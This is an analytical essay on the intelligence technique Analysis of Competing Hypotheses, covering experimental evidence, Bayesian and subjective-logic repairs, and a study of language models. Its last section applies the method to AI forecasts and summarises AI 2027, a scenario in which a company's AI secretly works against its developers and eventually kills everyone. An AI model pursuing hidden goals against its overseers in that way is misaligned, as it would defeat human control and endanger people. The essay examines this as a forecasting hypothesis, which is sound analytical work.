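Luck may also explain the results, because everyone in each experiment forecast the same election. If most students' first impression of the Honduran race happened to be right, any method that made them reconsider it would have lowered their score. Forecasting several dozen elections would test ACH much better than having several dozen students forecast one.

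Brasfield suggested that ACH may work less well when the hypotheses are nearly equally probable, as in a close election. The 2010 post adds that analysts hardly need ACH when one answer is almost certain. Brasfield's suggestion may explain his weak result, but together the two points leave ACH useful only for the cases in between, and analysts don't know in advance which cases those are.

Other studies can't settle whether using ACH is better than not using it. For example, *Evaluation of a Computer Support Tool for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (Pirolli, Good and colleagues, 2004) compared people using ACH software with people using ACH on paper.

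In 2017 Stephen Coulthart reviewed 12 structured techniques and called the evidence for ACH highly credible, a reading that Mandel and colleagues reject. Evidence from controlled experiments can be credible and still show that a technique does little. The experiments by then included Folker's, in which ACH helped in one of two tests; Brasfield's, which found a non-significant gain in accuracy; and MITRE's, in which ACH seemed to reduce confirmation bias only among people who had never been analysts. These results justified more research, but not confidence that ACH works. Coulthart's earlier dissertation on 12 core techniques, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, was more cautious and called its evaluation "a modest attempt".

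### A record that others can check

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer recommends the method for controversial issues when analysts want to leave an "audit trail" of what they considered and how they reached their judgement. Suppose an agency learns that an informant has been lying for two years. A colleague with the old matrix can delete every row that depends on him and see whether the conclusion changes. With only a narrative essay, she would have to guess how much the author had relied on him.

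This is a real advantage, but it depends on the analyst naming the source of each row and drawing a conclusion that follows from the matrix. In the British trial, more than a third of the analysts who used ACH reached a conclusion that didn't match their matrix. Deleting the informant's rows from one of those matrices would not show whether the analyst's conclusion still stood.

Readers of finished intelligence may never see the record. Artner and colleagues searched 63 papers from American agencies for any sign of a structured technique.

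| Papers | Number | With a structured technique | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 | scenarios (3), assumptions check, indicators, two teams arguing rival cases |
| National Intelligence Council papers posted in July 2014 | 14 | 4 | scenarios (2), a "what if" exercise, a list of indicators |
| DIA and CIA papers on four topics, 2013 | 20 | 8 | scenarios (5), brainstorming, indicators, historical analogies |

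ACH doesn't appear in the last column. Some analysts may have used it without saying so, but Artner and colleagues thought unmentioned techniques were unlikely in most of the CIA papers, because nearly all of those papers explained how the research was done. The sample included papers on factual questions, and none of them used a structured technique. This weakens the possible defence that the papers that used techniques were mainly about the future, whereas ACH is often more suitable for a factual question, such as what a factory makes.

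The RAND team judged that papers using structured techniques made their reasoning clearer and better separated assumptions from conclusions. However, most of the 2013 papers with scenarios didn't explain where the scenarios had come from, so using a structured technique doesn't guarantee a record that readers can check.

### Neglected hypotheses

The RAND review gives some support to the claim that structured techniques lead analysts to consider more possibilities. Papers that didn't use these techniques tended to predict one outcome, usually that current trends would continue. Papers that used them had a "clear advantage" in considering alternatives.

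This evidence is about scenarios and other techniques, not ACH. It doesn't show that the techniques caused the difference, because analysts who already had several possibilities in mind may have been more likely to choose a scenario exercise. A paper built around alternative scenarios will also contain alternatives almost by definition. Artner and colleagues presented the review as a pilot and did not assess whether the papers' predictions were accurate.

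The experiments on ACH provide little evidence about this benefit. Most of them, including the British trial, gave participants a complete list of hypotheses, so they didn't test Heuer's first step, which is to list the hypotheses. A group that spends an hour listing possibilities may well think of one that its members would have missed working alone. If so, the benefit comes from making the list, and an agency could keep that step and drop the ratings and the score.

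A longer list can also make probability estimates worse. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments, published by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in 2005, in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. The unpacking effect is a possible reason, since people who imagine each possibility in detail may overestimate the probability of each. Heuer and Pherson replied that intelligence agencies use scenarios to outline possible futures, not to predict which one will happen. That is a fair defence of scenarios but not of ACH, which ends by ranking the hypotheses by likelihood.

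### Disagreements among colleagues

Heuer and Pherson claim that each step of a structured technique prompts relevant discussion, which typically produces more new ideas "than any unstructured group process", according to *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), a reader's notes on their handbook.

A matrix might help analysts find the source of a disagreement. Suppose two analysts disagree about whether Iraq will retaliate for the missile strike in Heuer's example, and their matrices differ only in the row about Saddam Hussein's loss of face. They can then stop arguing about the other evidence, such as the radio broadcasts, and look at how he reacted to earlier humiliations. This works only if both analysts mean the same thing by "consistent", since otherwise they may just be disagreeing about the word.

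Heuer objected that academic experiments mostly test individuals, whereas agencies use the techniques to structure group discussion. This is a good reason not to treat the null results as final. But Artner and colleagues found little or no evidence that particular techniques improve group work either, and Convertino and colleagues found in a group experiment that like-minded teams using ACH became more biased.

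Research on devil's advocacy, in which someone is assigned to argue against the group's view, also gives reason for caution. Artner and colleagues cite studies in which it did not necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in the hypothesis they already preferred. A group may feel that it has dealt with the objections because someone recited them. A team that fills in columns for hypotheses none of its members believes could make the same mistake.

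### Good habits

The British trial is the best evidence for this claim. Analysts who used ACH were far more likely to consider diagnosticity and to check how sensitive their conclusion was, even though most of them ignored the method's counting rule.

The researchers observed these habits while the analysts worked through a response sheet that prompted them. They didn't test whether the analysts kept the habits a month later on a problem without the sheet. Heuer expected people to absorb the ideas with practice, and a follow-up test could show whether they do.

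The Honduran experiment suggests that some of the benefit may come from teaching people to weigh evidence. Students who had 20 minutes of this training before using ACH were right 65% of the time, compared with 45% for those who could use weights but had no extra training. The groups were too small to rule out chance. If the difference is real, an agency might gain more from the training than from the matrix, since the students who had neither the training nor the matrix did best.

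People also have to use a technique to learn from it. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* includes a survey of 80 analysts, a third of whom never used structured techniques. The army officers whom Trent, Voshell and Patterson studied resisted ACH, which doesn't prove that the method is bad, because people also resist checklists that work. But an agency that wants to teach good habits through ACH has to allow for the analysts who will never fill in a matrix.

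### Can ACH do no harm?

The 2010 post by Sources and Methods proposes that a method no more accurate than intuition must have other benefits that justify the time and effort it takes. If ACH took no time or effort, an agency might as well keep it even if all these benefits were uncertain.

The most obvious drawback of ACH is the time it takes. Nearly everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said many analysts found structured techniques too slow, especially for reports with short deadlines. In the MITRE experiment, 60 items of evidence and three hypotheses required 180 ratings. With seven hypotheses, the most Heuer recommends, the same evidence would require 420, not counting ratings of each item's credibility and relevance. The philosopher Tim van Gelder complained in 2008 that ACH requires far too many judgements, many of them based on unstated assumptions.

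Advocates answer that using a technique early saves time later, when colleagues edit the report and agree on its wording. This could be true, particularly if a dispute would otherwise surface the day before publication. The technique would be worth the time for a question whose answer could lead to war, but not for a routine report.

The evidence that ACH creates false confidence is weaker. Heuer reported that people who use ACH commonly become less sure of their favourite hypothesis, and the people who judged the graffiti cases were too cautious whether or not they used it. False confidence may be a greater danger for those who read the analysis. A policymaker who hears that analysts tested seven hypotheses against 60 items of evidence may trust the result more than she should, especially if several of the items came from one informant. In 2016, Artner and colleagues still listed policymakers'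 views of structured techniques as an open question.

The most serious problem the experiments have found with ACH is that it leads analysts to neglect base rates. In the study by Dhami and colleagues, analysts used base rates much less often with ACH than without it. If only one mobilisation in twenty leads to an attack, an analyst who forgets this and predicts an attack whenever the evidence favours one by 5 to 1 will be wrong about four times in five.

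A government may still want to prepare for an attack that has a one in five chance, but it would prepare differently if an attack were probable. In the British trial, ignoring base rates didn't measurably reduce accuracy, perhaps because almost half of the comparison group ignored them too and both groups did badly. Ignoring them should do the most harm where analysts would otherwise have used them well.

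### Why agencies continue to teach it

Experimental evidence was not the reason agencies adopted the techniques. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) observes that researchers disagreed about whether structured techniques improve analysis, while the American agencies remained committed to refining and teaching them. Three years later, a senior DIA officer told the RAND team that his agency was training all new analysts in four key techniques. None of the agencies the team asked routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of its work. Heuer had said in 2009 that no part of the intelligence community had the authority or resources to test them systematically.

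Heuer and Pherson defended the techniques by appealing to "face validity", arguing that it is reasonable to believe in a technique if it is designed to counter a known fault in human thinking and appears to succeed. This is a sensible way to choose which techniques to test first, but it can't replace the tests, because analysts who feel that a matrix has made them objective will think it worked whether or not it did. For the same reason, the money and time that agencies have spent on training are weak evidence that the techniques work.

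Gustafson defends structured techniques as a matter of accountability in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*. He argues that they reduce avoidable error and let commanders see how analysts reached an assessment, and he calls structured analysis "a professional obligation". Commanders need to understand the reasoning behind advice that could lead to deaths, but ACH is only one way to show that reasoning. In the British trial, the reasoning of analysts who chose their own methods matched their conclusions at least as often as that of analysts who used ACH.

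The official American analytic standards, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, allow methods other than ACH. Under the directive, analysts should describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty properly, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives where appropriate. Artner and colleagues used these standards to judge the 63 papers in their RAND study, and the study's list of them doesn't mention ACH. An agency could therefore keep ACH's list of hypotheses, row-by-row comparison and check on key assumptions, and replace the score with something better.

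## Repairs and replacements

Some researchers have tried to repair ACH's matrix. Others leave the analysts' method unchanged and correct the probabilities it produces afterwards, which has worked better in tests so far.

### Likelihoods in place of marks

The most direct repair is to replace the marks in the matrix with probabilities, so that supporting evidence and base rates count. Valtorta and colleagues did this by turning the matrix into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their possible effects. In the simplest version, arrows run from the hypotheses to the items of evidence. The analyst supplies a base rate for each hypothesis and the probability of each item of evidence under each hypothesis, and software applies Bayes' rule. Karvetski, Olson, Gantz and Cross proposed another version using Bayesian networks in 2013.

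In the example about Iranian oil facilities, Valtorta and colleagues give one item, a pipeline that crosses the border, a likelihood of 0.7 if terrorists are going to bomb the pipeline and 0.01 if they are not. This 70-to-1 ratio would raise the probability of a hypothesis from a base rate of 1% to 41%. The ACH matrix marks the same item with an ordinary plus.

These numbers are hard to defend, even as an illustration. The pipeline crosses the border whether or not anyone plans to bomb it, so the true ratio is 1 to 1. The crossing is a reason terrorists might choose the pipeline, so it belongs in the base rate. An analyst can overlook this when she writes a plus, but she is more likely to notice it if she has to estimate the probability of the crossing without a plot.

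Heuer's Iraq matrix also mixes the two kinds of item. Iraq's restraint in 1991, its wish to avoid another war and Saddam's fear of losing face are all reasons to expect one response or another before any new report arrives, so the analyst can use them to set the base rates. Saddam's public promise not to retaliate is equally probable under every hypothesis and drops out. Only two observations are left, and with invented figures the calculation looks like this:

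| | No retaliation | Minor attacks | Major attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Likelihood of more radio broadcasts to agents | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Likelihood of extra precautions at embassies | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Product of the three | 0.060 | 0.192 | 0.048 |
| **Probability** | **20%** | **64%** | **16%** |

Minor attacks are still the most probable outcome. But "no retaliation", which ranked last by Heuer's count, is now more probable than a major attack because its base rate is much higher.

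The calculation treats the broadcasts and the precautions as independent, although fear of a second American strike could explain both. The analyst can add this fear to the network. Suppose that an Iraq with no plan to retaliate has a 25% chance of fearing another strike. If it fears one, the chances of seeing the broadcasts and the precautions are 90% and 85%. If it doesn't, they are 10% and 25%. The overall chances of seeing each remain 30% and 40%, but the chance of seeing both rises from 12% to 21%. If the two observations remain independent under the other hypotheses, the probability of no retaliation rises from 20% to 30%.

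The result also depends heavily on the base rates. If the analyst had started with 70% for no retaliation, 25% for minor attacks and 5% for a major attack, no retaliation would now be the most likely outcome at 51%, with minor attacks at 41%. Two analysts who start from different base rates can at least see that they disagree about Iraq's general behaviour and not about the broadcasts.

Valtorta and colleagues recommend adding intermediate causes of this kind, especially to model rumours and deception. They also warn that the simplest network can't represent connections between hypotheses. In their example, "terrorists will bomb the refinery" and "terrorists will not launch an attack" are separate yes-or-no questions, so the network allows both answers to be yes. Separate questions also require more likelihoods. An item that depends on five of them needs one for each of the 32 possible combinations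 of answers, unless the analyst adopts a simplifying rule. Treating the hypotheses as five possible answers to one question lets only one of them be true and reduces the number of likelihoods per item to five.

Valtorta and colleagues suggest provisional numbers so that the analyst doesn't have to start with an empty table. But an arrow gets the same likelihood, 1 divided by the number of items of evidence, whether it comes from a plus or a minus. An analyst who left these numbers in place would lose all the information in her matrix.

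Valtorta and colleagues had not tested their method in operation. When Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin tried a simpler Bayesian procedure in their 2020 experiment, people still failed to allow for duplicated evidence. A network can represent a shared source correctly only if someone notices that the source is shared. A group may notice more shared sources than one person would, which is a reason to build the network together. *BARD* (2020) describes how to do this with the Delphi process, in which people give their views separately, see what the others think and then revise.

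### Teaching analysts to count cases

Analysts can also learn to apply Bayes' rule without software. Mandel and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Mandel in which intelligence analysts judged the probabilities of two possibilities, exactly one of which had to be true. At first, their two figures typically added to well below 100%. Training in Bayesian reasoning with "natural sampling trees" improved their performance.

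A natural sampling tree replaces percentages with counts of cases. Suppose an analyst knows only that a prisoner from Zuma speaks Zimban. She imagines 2,000 inhabitants and divides them by tribe, then counts the Zimban speakers in each branch:

| Tribe | Members | Speak Zimban | Share of all Zimban speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 100 | 75 | 9% |
| Bango | 400 | 100 | 12% |
| Conda | 600 | 450 | 53% |
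| Dengo | 900 | 225 | 26% |

The first division uses the base rates, so she can't forget them. The four answers add up to 100% because they are shares of the same 850 people. The tree therefore corrects two faults from the trial with 50 British analysts: neglected base rates and totals far above 100%.

The method is hardest to use on complex or one-off problems, where analysts need the most help. A problem with twelve features would require a very large tree or a series of small ones, and the analyst would still have to decide whether the features were independent. For a one-off event such as Iraq's response to a missile strike, the analyst would also have to make up the counts. But the training has improved analysts' probability judgements in an experiment, while trials of ACH have not shown a comparable benefit.

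### Recording how little is known

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Suppose an agency has checked eight reports from one informant and found four correct, but has never checked any from another. An analyst might reasonably give each informant a 50% chance of being right, although she knows a good deal about the first and nothing about the second. The F3 grade posed the same problem in the graffiti cases.

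Pope and Jøsang address this with subjective logic, which Jøsang (2013), in *Subjective Logic*, describes as a way to reason with probabilities that are themselves uncertain. The analyst divides her opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. The first informant might get 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the second 0, 0 and 1. To turn an opinion into a probability, she divides the uncertain part according to the base rate:

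probability = belief + base rate × uncertainty

With a base rate of 50%, both informants score 50%, but the analyst can see that she will probably learn more by checking the second one's reports. A patent on the method, *Intelligence analysis method and system using subjective logic*, requires a base rate for every hypothesis and a set of hypotheses that is exclusive and exhaustive.

The rule for combining evidence is less satisfactory. According to a related patent application, *Intelligence Analysis Method and System*, the analyst forms an opinion of the hypothesis from each item separately and then merges these opinions with a "consensus operator", which works much like a weighted average. Suppose two items each give an opinion of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, or a probability of 75% with a base rate of 50%. The consensus is about 76%. By Bayes' rule, it should be 90% if the items are independent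 and 75% if they share a source, so the consensus is nearly right only in the second case.

*Toward a Computational Theory of Evidence-Based Reasoning for Instructable Cognitive Agents* (Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues, 2019) describes software that helps analysts build arguments and makes a similar trade-off. The software sets the force of an item of evidence to the lower of its credibility and its relevance, and the combined force of several supporting items to that of the strongest one. This avoids double-counting an informant who appears twice, but it also means that five independent signs that an army is about to attack count no more than the strongest of them.

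### Writing down the reasons

A mark in a matrix doesn't show why the analyst chose it. In *Resolving Goal Conflicts via Argumentation-Based Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (2015), Murukannaiah, Kalia and colleagues address this by asking the analyst to write an argument linking the evidence to the conclusion. She chooses from a set of common argument patterns, each with its own critical questions. For an argument from expert opinion, she has to ask whether the expert is credible, whether other experts agree and what evidence the opinion is based on.

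In their example, a city can afford better security on its trains or at its hotels, but not both. American intelligence suspects an attack on the trains, British intelligence suspects the hotels, and the trains have just had new security systems installed. ACH counts two items against protecting the trains and one against protecting the hotels, so it favours the hotels. By working through the critical questions, the analyst then learns that American intelligence has helped to stop earlier attacks, and that attackers struck the Delhi metro even though it had the same security system. With these facts included, protecting the trains becomes the preferred option, with a belief of 0.63 against 0.15 for the hotels.

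The new facts account for much of this reversal, and an analyst who put them into an ordinary matrix might have changed her mind too. The questions helped by prompting the search for those facts.

Murukannaiah and colleagues tested this on 20 students, 10 for each method. The students had to rank trains, hotels and airports by their need for security, and could search a database of 34 statements about terrorism in Mumbai. Those who wrote arguments searched for more keywords and took significantly longer, but they did not find the task significantly harder or use significantly more of the statements.

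They also made a larger share of their assumptions explicit, but the scoring favoured them. Murukannaiah and colleagues counted any unexplained rating as a hidden assumption, and the ACH students handed in a matrix, which consists mostly of unexplained ratings. The comparison would have been fairer if the ACH group could have attached a note to each cell.

The students who wrote arguments agreed with each other more. Seven of the 10 put trains first, while the ACH group split evenly between trains and airports. The difference in agreement across the full rankings was statistically significant (p = .04). But each student's agreement score depends on everyone else's answers, so an ordinary significance test overstates the certainty of the result. The question also had no right answer, so the experiment can't show which group was more accurate.

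The arithmetic also needs repair. Murukannaiah and colleagues average the strength of the arguments for a conclusion together with the disbelief in the arguments against it. If one supporting argument has a belief of 0.8 and the analyst finds another with 0.4, her belief in the conclusion falls to 0.6, even though she has more support for it. An agency could use the critical questions to improve the record without the averaging.

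A written argument could also make a conclusion easier to test. Robinson proposes removing an argument from the diagram, along with its attacks on other arguments, and calculating whether the conclusion changes. This would partly automate Heuer's sixth step. *Argument mapping in intelligence analysis* recommends first using ACH or a Bayesian analysis to find the main hypotheses, then drawing a separate map for each.

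### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

All these repairs require analysts to learn a new procedure. An agency can instead let them work as they like and correct their probability estimates afterwards. The simplest correction uses the fact that the probabilities of mutually exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses must add up to 1.

Suppose an analyst gives four hypotheses probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2. Mandel and colleagues replace these with the closest set of probabilities that adds up to 1, measured by straight-line distance. Here this means subtracting 0.05 from each figure, which gives 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. They call this "coherentizing" the judgements.

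Applying it to the 50 British analysts' estimates reduced the mean error from 0.23 to 0.15. In standard deviations, the improvement was about twice as large in the ACH group as in the comparison group, whose totals had been closer to 1.

The correction can't add information the analyst didn't have. It never reverses the order of her hypotheses, so if she preferred the wrong tribe before the correction, she won't prefer the right one after it. It can also reduce the probability of unlikely hypotheses to zero. If an analyst's figures are 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05, the closest set that adds up to 1 is 0.65, 0.35, 0 and 0. Under Bayes' rule, no later evidence could then raise the hypothesis she had put at 20%. Dividing each figure by the total of 1.75 would leave that hypothesis at 11%, so an agency that worries about rare disasters might prefer to divide.

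A total below 1 may be deliberate. If three hypotheses get 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the analyst may have kept back 10% for an explanation that isn't on the list. Scaling the three up to add to 1 would reassign that 10% to the listed hypotheses.

Another correction moves probabilities away from 50% when forecasts are too cautious. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which Mandel and Barnes found that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident and that this adjustment could remove much of the bias. For example, squaring the odds turns 70% into about 84%. An agency should do this only if it has compared enough of its past forecasts with what happened to know that they were underconfident, because the adjustment would make overconfident forecasts worse.

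### Averaging several analysts

Mandel and colleagues next averaged the corrected probabilities across analysts. The average of all 50 had an error of 0.09, 61% lower than that of the original answers. To find out how much of this improvement came from the analysts' knowledge, they put random numbers through the same steps. The last figure in the random column is what a large group of random answers would approach.

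| | Analysts | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Corrected to add up to 1 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Corrected and averaged | 0.09 | about 0.13 |

The error fell by about 60% in both columns. Random answers improve because averaging moves all four towards 25%, which is closer to the truth than a typical random guess. Most of the analysts' 61% improvement is therefore not evidence that they knew anything. Their final error of 0.09 is barely lower than the 0.10 they would have got by copying the base rates from the question.

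The order of the probabilities is a better test. Averaging more random numbers doesn't bring them closer to the right order. When Mandel and colleagues averaged the probabilities from larger groups of analysts, the order became steadily more accurate. So the analysts knew something about which tribes were more probable, but too little for it to show in most individual answers.

Adding a second analyst significantly raised the chance of a smaller error, as did adding a third, but no single addition after that made a significant difference. This suggests that an agency could use small teams rather than 50 people for each question, although the result comes from one problem with one right answer.

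Mandel and colleagues also tried giving more weight to analysts whose original probabilities were closer to adding up to 1. Someone who answered 50% for each of the four tribes got 8% of the weight of a perfectly coherent analyst. This did slightly worse than weighting everyone equally, although an earlier study with general knowledge questions had found a substantial benefit. Equal weights are the safer choice until we know when weighting by coherence helps.

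In a 2020 experiment, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin also found large gains in accuracy from correction and averaging. Since averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, analysts should give their probabilities separately, before they discuss the case.

### Language models with a library of techniques

Language models can fill in a matrix in seconds, which would resolve the common complaint that ACH takes too long, but the matrix may not improve their answers. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models with and without a library of 12 structured techniques, including ACH, brainstorming and building a chronology, in *Before the Action*.

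Zhong and colleagues collected 988 documents, such as research papers, company filings and accident reports, and used a language model to rewrite them without their conclusions. The models being tested then had to propose hypotheses worth investigating. In the baseline condition, a model answered in one pass. In the other, it chose techniques from the library and applied them in sequence before answering. Another language model compared the answers in pairs, judging how well they were grounded in the facts and how much insight they offered, among other qualities. The researchers turned these verdicts into ratings that start at 1,500.

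The techniques helped nine of the models and hurt six, and the average change was almost exactly zero. Overall, a model's strength hardly predicted whether it would benefit, although Kimi K2.5, the weakest model in the baseline condition, gained 88 points and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, lost 58. Kimi's share of comparisons won rose from 12% to 21%, and Claude's fell from 72% to 57%.

Averaging the published ratings by subject shows a clearer pattern. In financial analysis, computer failures and accident investigations, the techniques raised the ratings by about 25 points on average, and 11 of the 15 models improved. In biomedicine, machine learning and social science, they lowered the ratings by about 25 points, and only three improved. Models had to give one main hypothesis in the scientific cases but could give several in the others. Techniques for generating and comparing alternatives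 may be of little use to a model that can submit only one. Zhong and colleagues also found that some models worked out several good hypotheses with the techniques and then dropped most of them from the final answer.

These results don't show whether ACH itself helped, because the models chose their own techniques and the ratings cover the whole library. Some of the gains may also have come from the extra steps, which gave a model more chances to work on the problem. To isolate the matrix's effect, an experimenter would have to compare ACH with an equally long analysis without a matrix.

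The ratings also measure how good the hypotheses looked, not whether they were true. Human experts ranked the models in nearly the same order as the automatic judge across 1,500 comparisons, though agreement was much weaker in biomedicine. This supports using the ratings to measure what experts find convincing, but it doesn't show whether a model that fills in a matrix would give better probabilities, which was the question in the trial with the 50 British analysts. The prisoner from Zuma would be an easy first test, as long as the experimenter changed the numbers so that the answer couldn't be in the model's training data.

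## AI risk scenarios set out as rival hypotheses

The analysts who judged the prisoner from Zuma knew that he belonged to one of four tribes, but people forecasting what AI will do have no such list. Their scenarios differ in length, subject and date, and anyone who wants to compare them in a matrix first has to turn them into hypotheses.

### Three accounts of the near future

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed scenarios, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI's help. Each new system helps build the next, so the multiple reaches 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September. In March 2027, OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms the best human coders, and in December it has one that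 far outperforms the best people at every cognitive task.

AI 2027 splits into two endings after researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional company, find signs in September 2027 that their AI is working against them. In one, the company keeps racing because a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people stay in control.

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to affect the economy and society much more slowly, over decades. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change how they work. Electric generators did little for productivity for nearly 40 years, until factory owners rearranged their factories around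 production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep control of AI by auditing it, monitoring it and limiting what it can access.

A third possibility is that AI stops improving much. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) describes four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and judges all of them plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range and, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, suggests that a shortage of data or energy could cause a plateau. According to another law firm, Trowers & Hamlins, capabilities level off in the stalled case and AI remains unreliable. Both reports consider a plateau plausible, but neither predicts one.

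### Why these are not yet hypotheses

Each account combines several claims. The first ending of *AI 2027* comes true only if AI takes over coding, this speeds up research enormously, the AI acquires hostile goals, the company carries on regardless, and the AI wins. If each step had a 70% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all five would be about 17%.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, described this trade-off in a 2026 episode of the AXRP podcast, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. A vague account is more likely to be true, but he thought working through a specific one was valuable even if that version was unlikely. This is a good reason to write a scenario, but the detail makes the scenario a poor hypothesis to put in a matrix. In *AI 2027*, for example, China steals OpenBrain's model in February 2027. If that month passes without a theft, the story as written is false, but AI could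 still become dangerous in much the same way.

The accounts also overlap. Authors from both sides co-wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. According to an abstract of the essay, listed under Kapoor (2025), they expect AI to behave mostly like an ordinary tool until someone builds "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with very broad abilities). They think AI will probably reach top scores on existing benchmarks, or standard tests, by 2028, and will still fail at some routine tasks through at least 2029. High benchmark scores and failures at routine tasks would therefore fit both accounts.

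*AI as Normal Technology* also overlaps with the plateau scenario. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, businesses would still spend years learning to use what they have, much as Narayanan and Kapoor predict. But their view doesn't require a plateau. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they write that capabilities may continue to advance rapidly, and that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. They also call their thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction", and a prescription can't be true or false.

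The dates are another difficulty. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians (the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance) were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best human coders was 2030. In July 2025 the team revised its forecast, pushing the median back another year and a half. By early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

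Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something, but an analyst who updates the date in a column to match the latest forecast will never find evidence against the hypothesis in that column. Narayanan and Kapoor present the opposite problem because they decline to give dated scenarios. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they replied that it would look much like 2025.

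### One question with a date

An analyst can get round these problems by asking one question and letting its possible answers be the hypotheses. For example, suppose she collects 1,000 projects that firms paid people to do remotely in 2026, such as building a website or preparing a set of accounts. How many of them will the best AI system on sale on 31 December 2030 be able to complete without help, to a standard the firms would accept? She divides the answers into three:

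- Transformation: at least 900.
- Gradual progress: fewer than 900, but at least 50 more than the best system on sale at the end of 2026 could complete.
- Plateau: fewer than 900, and less than 50 more than the 2026 system could complete.

Exactly one of these must be true as long as someone survives to mark the projects. If AI kills everyone, the analyst can count that outcome as transformation.

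Both endings of *AI 2027* belong under transformation, as would the same story if it happened three years later. Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits best under gradual progress. They accept in the joint essay that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. However, the question is about what AI can do, and much of their argument is about whether people will use it. If AI could complete 950 of the projects but few firms used it for them, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been wrong about the technology but right about adoption.

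The question also leaves out whether AI will turn against people, which is the main reason to worry about *AI 2027*. An analyst would need a second question for that, with its own date and matrix. Combining the two questions in one set of hypotheses would recreate the long chains of claims she was trying to remove.

### Five findings from 2026

METR, an American research organisation, measures how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that AI can complete. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the length of task AI could manage with 80% reliability was doubling about every four months. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tests are unreliable above 16 hours, which makes the trend hard to follow further.

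AI has also improved quickly at mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems from Epoch AI, a research institute. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the hardest tier. The best score on the original version in July 2025 was about 5%.

Business use has grown more slowly. The share of American firms using AI, measured by the same Census question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. These figures come from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (August 2026).

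In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The 26% figure also doesn't measure how much faster research became. In an earlier survey, the median estimate from Anthropic's technical staff was that AI had doubled their coding speed. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, this implies a much smaller speedup for research as a whole, because a shortage of computing power holds research back.

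AI companies are earning more than *AI 2027* predicted. In the scenario, the leading company's revenue reaches an annual rate of $55 billion in 2026. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026), citing one source, that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

### The count and Bayes' rule

The percentages in the matrix are invented likelihoods of seeing each finding by autumn 2026. C means consistent (50% or more) and I means inconsistent (below 50%).

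| Finding | Transformation | Gradual progress | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length doubles about every four months | C (90%) | C (60%) | I (40%) |
| AI solves nearly all the hardest FrontierMath problems | C (80%) | C (60%) | I (40%) |
| Business use rises 4 points in eight months | I (40%) | C (60%) | C (60%) |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research | C (70%) | C (50%) | I (30%) |
| An AI company's revenue passes a rate of $55 billion a year | C (60%) | C (60%) | C (60%) |
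| **Inconsistent findings** | **1** | **0** | **3** |
| **Product of the likelihoods** | **0.121** | **0.065** | **0.017** |

A plateau gets somewhat lower figures, on the assumption that a slowdown would probably have shown some early signs. The figures aren't very low, because progress could be fast until late 2026 and then stop. The growth in business use counts only slightly against transformation, because in *AI 2027* the important changes happen inside one company before most firms notice them.

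Heuer's count puts gradual progress first, transformation second and a plateau last. If all three had the same base rate, Bayes' rule would instead put transformation first, at nearly twice the probability of gradual progress.

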